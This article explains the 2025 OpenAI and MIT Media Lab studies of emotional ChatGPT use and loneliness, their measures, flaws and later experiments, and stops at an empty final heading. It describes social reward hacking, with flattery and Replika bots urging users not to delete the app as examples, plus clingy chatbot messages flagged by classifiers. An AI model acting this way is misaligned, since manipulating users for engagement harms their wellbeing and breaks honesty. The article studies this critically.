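# The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab studies of heavy ChatGPT use and loneliness

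## What the studies asked and how they measured wellbeing

In early 2025 more than 400 million people used OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, each week, some of them for comfort or company as well as for answers. On 21 March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released two linked studies of how such use relates to people's wellbeing. They call this "affective use", meaning use that involves emotional engagement, such as seeking comfort or expressing affection. They announced the studies jointly in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

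*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform analysis that used automated classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations and a short survey of users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that 981 people completed. The researchers gave participants ChatGPT accounts, randomly assigned them to different versions of the chatbot and different kinds of conversation, and had them fill in questionnaires about their social and emotional lives. OpenAI's announcement said the platform analysis covered nearly 40 million interactions, but that number seems to correspond to the roughly 36 million results the classifiers returned on the 3 million conversations.

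Both papers have the same eleven authors, four from OpenAI and seven from the Media Lab. OpenAI's staff built the classifiers and did the platform analysis, consulting the MIT authors on the survey questions. The announcement credits the trial to the Media Lab team, but according to the contributions note in Phang and colleagues, the two groups designed, ran and analyzed it together. So neither study is independent of OpenAI, whose product they examine. The platform analysis probably could not have been, since OpenAI holds the conversations.

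### Why the question arose

The immediate reason for the studies was ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which was new in late 2024. It uses a single model that takes in and produces sound, so people can talk with it in real time. The older Standard Voice Mode turned the user's speech into text, passed the text to a language model and read the reply aloud. Phang and colleagues expected real-time speech to draw people into affective use more than typing does, and to affect their wellbeing more.

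Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) had set out the more general worry behind this a month earlier, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. "Alignment" is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Much of the research treats what people want as fixed in advance. Kirk and colleagues argue that this assumption fails once someone has a long-running relationship with a chatbot, because the relationship changes both what the person wants and how they judge what they get. A system could then score well at satisfying wants that it had helped to change. Socioaffective alignment is their name for aligning a system while taking this mutual influence into account.

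Kirk and colleagues worry most about social reward hacking. In AI safety research, reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In social reward hacking, an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions. This earns it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings, while harming the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. Flattery is the most familiar case, because developers train models on human approval and people tend to approve of agreement and praise. Kirk and colleagues also cite chatbots from the companion app Replika that tried to talk users out of deleting the app. They think social reward hacking may be most worrying when nobody intends it.

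The two studies can look for symptoms of social reward hacking, but they do not test for it directly. A direct test would have to distinguish a model that pushes a user into affective use from one that merely serves a desire the user already had, and Phang and colleagues list this among the problems they have not solved.

### The four outcomes

Only the trial measured wellbeing with questionnaires, using four scores from existing ones. Each score is the average of a participant's answers to the items on a questionnaire, with the scoring reversed for items worded in the opposite direction.

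| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8-item version | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialization | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6-item version | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | Affective Dependence Scale, 9-item version | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

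The loneliness scale measures how lonely people feel by asking them to rate how often statements such as "I lack companionship" and "I feel left out" apply to them. Someone with a busy social life can therefore score high, and someone who is content to be alone can score low.

The socialization score is the one most likely to mislead, because its name suggests time spent with others, while the Lubben items measure numbers of people. For example, participants report how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, and how many friends they feel close enough to that they could call on them for help. Answers range from none (0 points) to nine or more (5 points). A participant who used to see the same three friends every other evening, but now sees them once a month and spends the other evenings with ChatGPT, would give the same answer on the item about monthly contact with friends.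 A fall in the score means fewer contacts or fewer close ones. It cannot directly show that chatbot time has displaced time with people, which is what many readers will want to know.

Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at losing it. The scale comes from research on dependence between partners, where it covers things like intense longing, loss of autonomy and self-deception. It is unclear how well these apply to software. In the platform survey, users could agree or disagree with a simpler statement of the same kind, "I will feel upset if I lose access to ChatGPT".

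Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that disrupts the rest of life. Its questionnaire is modeled on addiction and covers preoccupation with ChatGPT, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control, and using ChatGPT to change one's mood. The two scales measure related things, but a person could use ChatGPT compulsively for homework without feeling attached to it.

For emotional dependence and problematic use, the "before" score comes from people who had already spent a week with their assigned chatbot, so comparing week 1 with week 4 will miss any effect that appeared in the first few days. All four scores in the table are also self-reported, and people who suspect that they rely on a chatbot too much may not want to say so.

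The platform survey had only eleven multiple-choice questions. For most of them, respondents rated their agreement with a statement, such as "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend", on a five-point scale. Answering was voluntary, and 4,076 people responded. Some were power users, who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day of the study. The others were a random sample of that mode's users. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey missed people who never opened the site.

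### How the automated classifiers work

OpenAI's researchers wanted to study millions of private conversations without anyone reading them. They wrote a set of 25 questions, called EmoClassifiersV1, and had a language model answer them to detect affective cues, the signs of emotional engagement in a message.

A filter first removes non-English conversations. The model then answers five broad questions about each conversation as a whole: whether it contains signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, or dependence on the chatbot. Each of twenty narrower questions is linked to one or more of these. The model answers a narrower question only if it answered "yes" to at least one of the linked broad questions. Otherwise the software records a "no", which saves a great deal of computation because most conversations have little emotional content. Twelve of the narrower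 questions concern the user's messages (such as whether the user is seeking support), six concern the chatbot's, and two concern an exchange between them. The researchers then calculate the share of each user's conversations that triggered each classifier.

The "Pet Name" classifier is an example of a single step. The model receives general instructions, such as to disregard the text of a story that the user wants help writing, and a piece of conversation with the last message marked. It is then asked, "Does the assistant's message involve the use of a pet name", with "honey", "sweetie" and "baby" as examples, and must reply yes, no or unsure. In the sample that Phang and colleagues print, the user calls ChatGPT a best friend and ChatGPT answers "Neat!" The correct reply is no, because the marked message contains no pet name. A different classifier covers the user's affectionate remark.

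The method covers millions of conversations cheaply. The software stored only the categories, not the text, which kept the conversations private but meant the researchers could not read a flagged conversation to see what was happening in it.

The classifiers make mistakes. Phang and colleagues checked each one against a small set of internal examples, and they offer the results as descriptive statistics about groups of users, not as a precise account of any one conversation. Later work on a similar tool gives some idea of where the errors fall. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) compared two other language-model classifiers with human labels on 194 conversations from India, Brazil, Pakistan and Nigeria. Agreement was substantial overall, but the model too often labeled a conversation as "expressing" when human readers had labeled it a request for information or for a task. Very few of the emotional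 conversations were purely emotional. Most mixed a personal disclosure with a practical request, and even people find the boundary unclear in those cases.

For the closer analysis, the researchers kept only power users with more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000 people. The data therefore don't show what affective use looks like in other languages.

Length is a subtler problem. In the trial, the model judged messages one at a time, and a single positive was enough to flag the whole conversation. Suppose that a classifier wrongly fires on 1% of messages. A conversation of 10 messages then has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and one of 100 messages about 63%. Heavy users tend to have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they were not. Phang and colleagues tested a correction. If $m$ of a conversation's $N$ messages are flagged,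 they score it by the chance that a random sample of $K$ messages would include at least one of them:

$$1 - \binom{N-m}{K} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

If one of a conversation's 40 messages is flagged and the correction samples 10, the conversation counts as 0.25 instead of 1. The general pattern across light and heavy users held after the correction, though the heaviest users' scores fell somewhat. Most of the published figures are uncorrected. In the platform analysis, the model judged each conversation as a whole, so this calculation does not apply there, although a longer conversation still gives the model more text to misread.

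Two of the broad classifiers, "loneliness" and "problematic use", share their names with two of the trial's outcomes but measure different things. The loneliness classifier flags conversations containing language that suggests loneliness, while the trial's loneliness score is based on what participants reported about their own lives. The two measures may well be correlated.

### What random assignment can show

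If people who talk to ChatGPT for an hour a day turn out to be lonelier than people who talk to it for five minutes, that correlation has at least three possible explanations. Long conversations may make people lonely, lonely people may seek out long conversations, or something else, such as a breakup or a move to a new city, may cause both. Fang raised the question of which way the link runs in an interview for AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. Data from more users will not settle it if those users also chose how long to talk.

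Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance alone decides who talks to which chatbot, people who are lonely, recently divorced or naturally sociable will be spread about evenly across the groups. If the groups then differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from what the researchers assigned.

The researchers assigned each participant in the trial a version of the chatbot (text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a neutral, more distant one) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). This made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each. The team's two preregistered research questions were about exactly these assigned differences.

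The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day and let them continue for as long as they liked. Participants therefore largely chose their own daily duration, meaning their average minutes of use per day, so any link between duration and loneliness is a correlation, even though the study was an experiment. The researchers estimated duration from the gaps between messages, counting a gap in full if it was under a minute and as 15 seconds otherwise. This method tends to underestimate time spent, and may do so more for people who type long messages.

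Two features of the trial limit even its causal comparisons. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare versions of the chatbot but cannot show the effect of using a chatbot rather than none. Also, only 981 of the 2,539 people the team recruited completed the study. If different kinds of people dropped out depending on which version they used, the remaining groups would be less comparable.

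### The dispute over paternalism

If an adult asks a chatbot for an hour of company every evening, should the chatbot provide it, or hold back if the habit seems to be bad for them over months? Holding back would be paternalism, which means limiting or steering what a person gets, for their own good, against or without their stated wish. Kirk and colleagues put this choice first among the dilemmas of human-AI relationships. They describe it as a conflict between a user's present and future selves and do not claim to know how much weight each self should get.

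It isn't always clear what counts as steering, either. Phang and colleagues describe a model that encourages a discouraged user to keep learning a new language. The model is trying to influence the user's preferences, but toward a goal the user chose. When a user wants an hour of company every night, there may be no such goal to appeal to, only the wish itself and someone's guess about its effects. This is why the direction of the link between heavy use and loneliness matters. A chatbot that cuts long conversations short may help its users if those conversations make them lonelier, but it may take away something that helps if lonely people simply talk longer.

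## What the two studies reported in March 2025

### Whom the platform analysis covered

Phang and colleagues expected most affective use to be among heavy ChatGPT users, so they singled out power users, the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode. They ranked people by messages sent per day, and anyone who qualified once stayed in the group for the rest of the study, however little they used ChatGPT afterwards. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users, whom they call control users.

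The power users and control users were all voice users. Power users also tended to type more than control users, but the researchers ran the classifiers only on transcripts of Advanced Voice Mode conversations. The main results therefore do not describe the many people who only type.

Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* changed the "nearly 40 million" interactions in OpenAI's announcement to "over 40 million", but there were only a little over 3 million conversations. "Interactions" could mean the roughly 36 million classifier answers. These average about 12 per conversation, which fits a method that applies between 5 and 25 questions to each English conversation, whereas 40 million conversations would have required at least 200 million answers. The word could also mean messages, since about 13 per conversation would be plausible.

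The survey ran in mid-November 2024 and drew replies from 4,076 people, of whom 2,333 were control users and 1,743 were power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. Power users also expected to be a little more upset if ChatGPT's voice or personality changed. Control users reported slightly more enjoyment of casual conversation with ChatGPT, whereas one would expect the reverse if heavy voice users mainly wanted company.

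### How concentrated affective use was

The two groups differed more clearly in their conversations than in their survey answers. Power users triggered every classifier more often than control users did, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues give three examples of these large gaps, all concerning ChatGPT's messages rather than the user's: using a pet name, expressing a desire of its own (such as wishing the user would tell it more), and making clingy or needy demands.

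Social reward hacking might produce this pattern, but users may simply have asked for it. ChatGPT lets people write standing instructions about how it should respond, and someone could use these to set up an affectionate character. The researchers found similar distributions of classifier results among power users with and without standing instructions. This is some evidence against standing instructions as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out requests that users made during conversations.

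For three months, the researchers followed the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For each classifier, they ranked these users by the share of their conversations that triggered it. For most classifiers, most users triggered it in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The share climbed among the top tenth of users and passed 50% for a few people.

Phang and colleagues conclude that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of affective use. Their charts support this for each classifier, but each chart ranks users separately. The 600 or so people who most often sought emotional support may not be the same 600 who were most often called pet names, and the charts cannot show how many people were at the top for several classifiers at once.

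In its announcement, OpenAI stated the result more broadly, saying that emotional engagement with ChatGPT "is rare in real-world usage". This seems right for voice users, and if anything cautious, because the researchers chose power users expecting to find more affective use among them. But even a tiny fraction of 400 million weekly users would be a lot of people, and the study does not estimate how many users engage with ChatGPT emotionally.

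The researchers also compared survey answers with how people talked to ChatGPT, though only for about 400 respondents who spoke mostly English. Those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. More of their conversations also contained affection toward the chatbot, talk of it as if it were human, and requests for support. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real, because the survey answers did not depend on them. The evidence is limited, since only a minority of survey respondents considered ChatGPT a friend.

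### Whether users changed over three months

Phang and colleagues checked whether power users' conversations became more emotional over the weeks, as they might if talking to ChatGPT tended to draw people in. They included only those with at least 14 days of use, about half of the group. For each person and each classifier, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered the classifier and fitted a straight line to the daily figures. The slope of the line shows how fast the share rose or fell. If pet names appeared in 10% of someone's conversations at the start and the share rose steadily to 40% over 60 days, the slope would be half a percentage point a day.

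Most slopes were close to zero or slightly negative. A small number of users showed a clear rise in particular cues, and others a clear fall. The researchers did not know enough about these users' lives to say whether the chatbot's behavior contributed to the changes. For example, someone might start asking for comfort every evening because they had just lost a job.

The flat average is weaker evidence against a gradual rise in attachment to ChatGPT than it looks, because the researchers began following people only once they were already among the heaviest users. They would have missed any rise in the weeks before that. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing users this way may have biased their results.

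### Why voice conversations looked more emotional

Before the main analysis, Phang and colleagues ran the classifiers on a separate set of 398,707 text and voice conversations from October and November 2024. Voice conversations triggered most classifiers between 3 and 10 times as often as text conversations did. This appears to confirm their expectation that speech draws people into affective use. But the older Standard Voice Mode, which reads out the replies of a text model, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode did. If real-time speech made people emotional, the newer mode should have triggered them more often. The researchers suggest that people may not have got used to the newer mode yet.

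The trial offered a better comparison because the researchers assigned participants to talk or type. The large gap disappeared in the trial: the classifiers for users' messages showed no clear difference between voice and text, and those for the chatbot's messages flagged text more often than either voice. Phang and colleagues infer that on the real platform, people who want emotional contact choose voice.

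The same sorting could happen within one person's day. Someone might type while fixing a spreadsheet and switch to voice for a chat on the walk home. Their voice conversations would then look far more emotional than their typed ones, even if speaking had no effect on them. Much of the gap on the platform may reflect what people type about.

Voice may still have some influence of its own. Among the trial participants who could talk about anything, those with the engaging voice were significantly more likely to spend their conversations on small talk. (Here and below, "significantly" means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.) The researchers assigned the voice, so self-selection cannot easily explain this result.

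The trial also let the researchers test whether people respond more warmly to a warmer chatbot. The engaging voice produced more affective cues than the neutral voice, as intended, but its users did not clearly show more of them than the neutral voice's users did. Users who were lonelier at the start of the trial did show more cues.

### How the trial worked

The team recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch, an online service that finds participants for studies, and paid $100 to those who completed the four weeks. The 981 completers had to fill in the questionnaires before, during and after the trial, miss the short daily one for no more than three days in a row, and have at least ten conversations with their assigned version of the chatbot. They were adults in the United States, with nearly equal numbers of men and women, and the largest age group was 31 to 40. Nearly 70% had never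 used ChatGPT's voice mode.

Participants with the text version could only type. The two voice versions both used Advanced Voice Mode and differed in a few sentences that the researchers added to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. For the engaging voice, the addition started "You are delightful, spirited, and captivating" and instructed the model to "express your feelings openly" and reflect the user's emotions. For the neutral voice, it started "You are formal, composed, and efficient" and called for a neutral tone "regardless of the user's emotional state". The researchers also randomly assigned each voice participant to hear either Ember, which sounds like a man, or Sol, which sounds like a woman.

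The researchers set the type of conversation through daily prompts. The personal group got prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory," while the non-personal group got ones such as "Help me learn how to save money and budget effectively." The open-ended group got no prompts and could talk about whatever they wanted.

Participants assigned a voice version could still type, because the researchers had no way to switch text off. Phang and colleagues point out that the trial probably reduced affective use, since most such use is voluntary and many participants were given a topic and a voice they would not have chosen.

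### What counted as heavy use

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, just over the five minutes the researchers had asked for. Fang and colleagues report that individual averages ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes a day, so the heaviest user spent about 13 hours with the chatbot over the four weeks.

"Heavy use" in the trial's results means roughly 10 or 20 minutes a day. Nobody in the trial talked to a chatbot for several hours every evening, so applying the results to people who do means assuming that the pattern continues far beyond the range of the data. The power users in the platform analysis may have included some of these people, but their loneliness is unknown.

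### Time spent and wellbeing

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the four weeks than at the start, and they socialized slightly less. Since everyone used ChatGPT, there was no comparison group to show whether it caused either change.

The result that made the news was that participants with a longer daily duration ended the trial with worse scores on all four outcomes than those with a shorter one. Fang and colleagues reported this in the version of the trial paper they posted in March 2025 (the March version). They used regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity varies with another while holding other things equal. The figures below show the estimated difference in final score for each additional standard deviation of daily duration. A standard deviation measures how widely participants were spread around the average.

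| Outcome | Difference in final score | Range of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | 1 to 4 |
| Socialization | −0.05 | 0 to 5 |
| Emotional dependence | +0.10 | 1 to 5 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | 1 to 5 |

These numbers are small. A difference of 0.03 in loneliness is roughly equivalent to one participant in four moving up one step on one of the scale's eight items.

Loneliness is also the least consistent of the four outcomes. Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten equal groups by total time spent using ChatGPT. In the groups with the heaviest use, socialization fell significantly, while emotional dependence and problematic use rose, but they report no matching trend for loneliness. Engadget nevertheless summarized the finding as "the more time users spend talking to ChatGPT, the lonelier they feel", and put loneliness in the headline.

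The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. Among people who could choose their topics, small talk made up a larger share of conversations the more they used the chatbot. Heavier users also triggered the affective classifiers more often. So the people who went well beyond the required five minutes seem to have been chatting, at least in part, and not just getting more practical help with tasks like budgeting.

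People who spent more time using ChatGPT also tended to start out with slightly lower socialization. The correlation was −0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Time spent was more strongly correlated with the change in socialization, at −0.217, meaning that heavier users tended to fare worse. Yet people who began with few contacts tended to gain a little, even though they tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, while people who began with many tended to lose some (a correlation of −0.069). Phang and colleagues think this may be regression to the mean. An unusually low score is partly due to chance, such as a quiet month, so the next one will tend to be higher whatever the person does in between.

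OpenAI's announcement also reported that people who tended to become strongly attached in relationships, and people who saw the chatbot as a friend that could fit into their personal life, were more likely to have worse outcomes. It described these links, like the one with time spent, as correlations rather than effects.

### The claims about voice and topic

The March version also reported that the chatbot version and type of conversation assigned to participants made a difference. These claims concerned the trial's main questions, and the team later withdrew them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), as revised on 2 October 2025 (the October revision), reports detecting no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The original claims still matter because the announcement and other accounts from March 2025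 repeat them.

Among participants who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice reportedly ended up significantly less lonely than those who typed, less dependent on the chatbot and with less problematic use. This advantage faded as daily use increased. With long daily use, participants with the neutral voice socialized less and showed more problematic use than those who typed.

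OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "voice modes" were associated with worse outcomes under prolonged daily use, but Phang and colleagues reported this only for the neutral voice. People who read only the announcement might have concluded that long conversations with any voice were risky, although OpenAI did note there that the engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the other modes. Phang and colleagues also found a possible benefit of the engaging voice. Participants who scored high on dependence or problematic use early in the trial improved more with it than with text.

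Compared with open-ended conversation, personal conversation was associated with more loneliness but less emotional dependence and less problematic use, though these differences were no longer significant with longer use. According to the announcement, non-personal conversation tended to increase emotional dependence, especially among heavy users. It is hard to see why talking about household budgets would make people more attached to a chatbot than talking about their most treasured memories. The October revision reports no significant effect of the assigned topic, so the effect may not be real.

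## Whether heavy use causes loneliness

In the October revision, Fang and colleagues withdrew the trial's claims about voice and topic but kept the link with time spent. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more appealing as company, also tended to depend on it more and to show more problematic use.

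The randomized part of the trial therefore doesn't show either that one kind of chatbot or conversation makes people lonelier than another or that they are all equivalent. Each version of the chatbot had about 327 users. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat less if adjusted for starting scores, so the trial could easily have missed smaller effects.

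### A probable error in the March tables

Fang and colleagues do not explain the change in their abstract, but the March tables suggest a possible reason. The regressions list 981 observations, one per participant, but 4,896 degrees of freedom. Degrees of freedom are the number of separate data points minus the number of quantities the regression estimates, so 981 observations cannot give more than 981 degrees of freedom. Five times 981 is 4,905, and subtracting nine estimated quantities gives 4,896. The most likely explanation is that the software counted every participant five times, perhaps because the data had a separate row for each round of questionnaires. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and the team may have had other reasons for the revision.

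Counting each person five times makes results look more certain than they are. If a pollster counted each of 981 completed questionnaires five times, for a total of 4,905, the averages would stay the same. But the standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, would shrink by a factor of about 2.24, the square root of 5.

In March the team reported that participants with the neutral voice ended up 0.040 points less lonely than those who typed, with a standard error of 0.014. An estimate usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, and this one was nearly three times. If the four extra rows per person added no information, the standard error should be multiplied by 2.24, which gives 0.031. The estimate would then be only 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily produce it. The factor of 2.24 is an upper bound,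 because any information in the extra rows would make the correction smaller.

The March version also included a model designed for repeated measurements of the same people. It showed no significant effect of voice or topic, which fits this explanation.

Overcounting alone cannot explain why this result disappeared, though. The engaging voice reportedly reduced emotional dependence by 0.114 points compared with text, with a standard error of 0.020. Even after the full correction for overcounting, the estimate is about 2.5 times its standard error and still significant. The team may have applied a stricter threshold for significance because it was testing two voices and two topics against four outcomes. With 16 comparisons, a common correction requires an estimate to be about three times its standard error, and this one would fall short. Or the team may have changed how it handled daily duration,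 which was a separate problem.

### How strong the link with time is

In the March version, participants ended the trial 0.034 points lonelier for each additional standard deviation of daily duration. Loneliness scores at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77, so this difference is about 0.04 standard deviations. If 100 participants were lined up from least to most lonely, someone whose daily duration was two standard deviations above average would stand only three or four places further along than an otherwise similar person with average use.

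The link with emotional dependence was over three times as strong, at 0.106 points, or about 0.15 times that score's spread of 0.73. But it is also harder to interpret, because people who feel a need for something tend to use it a lot. Heavy users would probably score higher on dependence even if their use had not caused it.

### What could distort the trial's results

About 61% of the people who enrolled are missing from the final sample. People who felt worse after talking to the chatbot may have quit, and if many did, the trial understates the harm. People who found the formal, neutral voice dull may also have quit. That would leave unusually keen users in the neutral-voice group, so its results would partly reflect who stayed.

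The March comparisons between voice and text controlled for daily duration, but the assigned version itself affected how long people used ChatGPT. Suppose the engaging voice keeps mildly interested people chatting for ten minutes a day, while only very keen people type for that long. Among people who spent ten minutes a day, the voice users would then be less keen than the text users, so the groups would no longer be comparable in the way random assignment was meant to ensure. The duration estimates could make this worse, since they probably missed more of typists' time than of talkers' time.

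The researchers first measured emotional dependence and problematic use at the end of week 1, so they had no true starting scores for either. Adjusting for the week 1 scores would remove part of any effect that appeared within days, making the chatbot look less harmful than it was. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial could not show whether having one left even light users better or worse off.

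Finally, every participant used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced. A model that flatters people less, or remembers more about them, might affect them differently. This makes the results harder to apply to current products, though it doesn't cast doubt on what happened in the trial.

### Whether lonely people talk longer

The correlations that Phang and colleagues reported offer a little evidence on whether chatbot use reduces socialization or low socialization leads to more use. Time spent with the chatbot had a correlation of −0.09 with socialization at the start and −0.217 with the later change in socialization. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is less than 1% for the first pair and about 5% for the second.

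This counts against the simplest version of reverse causation, in which people who were already isolated when they joined the trial talked to the chatbot for longer as a result. It does not rule out other versions, because participants' use and social lives were changing over the same four weeks. Someone whose closest friend moved away in week 2 might then have turned to the chatbot. In the data, that person would look just like someone who lost touch with a friend because of the chatbot.

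A longer study can at least show which change tends to come first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test whether social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness, and whether loneliness predicted later use. The results depended on how they measured loneliness.

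When emotional isolation was measured with a single question, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, which may explain the difference. A person's sense of connection to others may change too slowly for a few months of chatbot use to affect it, while a feeling of isolation can come and go. But a bad week can also more easily change the answer to one question, so the single-question result is not clearly better.

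The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* says the increased use "led to" more isolation. The study cannot establish this, because Folk and Dunn did not assign anyone to use a chatbot. They call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

### What happened when people stopped using AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, compared giving up AI assistants for 14 days with giving them up for one day. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no such comparison. Zhao and Wang's team recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, about three times the average in the earlier trial, and randomly assigned 306 to the 14-day group and 319 to the one-day group. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants'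 ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

The researchers had the control group abstain for a day so that both groups would have a similar experience of the study. They intended this to reduce dropout and to make people less likely to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers expected it.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time). The 14-day group also saw more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations, and reported more social support. In daily reports, the gap between the groups in how many people they interacted with grew over the two weeks. The 14-day group didn't work noticeably more or less than the control group, and its mood and general wellbeing did not significantly improve.

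Some participants said they had asked family members for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked an AI. But this kind of substitution came up in only about 8% of the 14-day group's written answers. Better social interactions came up in about 42%, and little or no change in another 42%.

This experiment is better evidence of causation than anything in the March studies, but it concerns a different kind of use. For 84% of participants, productivity was the most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether everyday, mostly practical use replaces small exchanges with other people. It provides little evidence about people who spend every evening confiding in a chatbot. They might gain more from stopping, because it would free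 up more time for friends, or they might lose their main source of comfort.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the benefit of giving up ChatGPT hardly varied with how much time people had spent on it each day. If those hours caused loneliness, the heaviest daily users would be expected to benefit most. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because AI becomes more embedded in people's routines over the years. However, daily time was self-reported, and an experiment that only just detected an average effect would struggle to detect differences in that effect between users.

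The study may also have overestimated the size of the effect. The researchers planned their sample to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. When an experiment is too small to detect an effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The researchers also changed their main analysis from the one they had preregistered, though they report that a version of the original gave estimates similar in size and direction.

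Dropout was also higher in the control group, where 26% did not complete the final questionnaire, compared with 14% of the 14-day group. The bonus for complying may explain this, since it was \$80 for 14 days and \$5.71 for one. If the control participants who left were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of abstaining would look larger than it was. Weighting the results for dropout did not change them much, but weighting can only correct for differences that the researchers measured.

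Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02), and reported using AI much less. But the two groups' use did not differ significantly among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records. Those people may not have been typical, or their records may have varied too much to show a real difference. Alternatively, people who had given up AI for two weeks may have come to see themselves as lighter users than they were. The loneliness scores are also self-reported, so they could be biased in a similar way.

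### What happened when people were asked to confide in AI

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes an experiment in France that came closer to testing affective use. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the second, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365 and reports that those who confided in an AI found the conversations pleasant but also spent less time in person with friends and family.

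Participants were randomly assigned to these conversations, so lonely people seeking out chatbots cannot explain the result. This is the strongest evidence here that personal conversations with AI can make people lonelier, though the effect may be small. In the experiment's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that with 8,000 participants they could detect a difference as small as 0.06 standard deviations.

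It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the AI. People told to discuss personal matters every day may brood on them more, and might have done the same if they had written in a diary instead. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may in some cases prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. People who choose to confide in a chatbot may also respond differently from people who do it because a researcher asked them to.

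Smaller experiments have not found the same harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. But an experiment with about 90 people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so this one could have missed effects several times larger than the one Zhao and colleagues found.

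Guingrich and Graziano did find that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact from it on their relationships with family and friends. This is another correlation, since the researchers did not assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) describes a trial with first-year university students. Talking to a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend eased loneliness no more than journaling did, while texting with another student reduced it.

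The clearest opposing evidence comes from experiments described in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. People felt significantly less lonely after one 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, and the reduction was about the same as after talking to a person. Having such a conversation every day for a week also reduced loneliness.

These results can fit with the French ones if the experiments measured different things. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening but make someone slightly less likely to call a friend, and the harm from the missed calls would appear only over several weeks. The French participants' pleasant conversations and solitary dinners are consistent with this, but the experiment did not test whether one led to the other.

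## How both sides of the paternalism dispute use the findings

### What the researchers suggested

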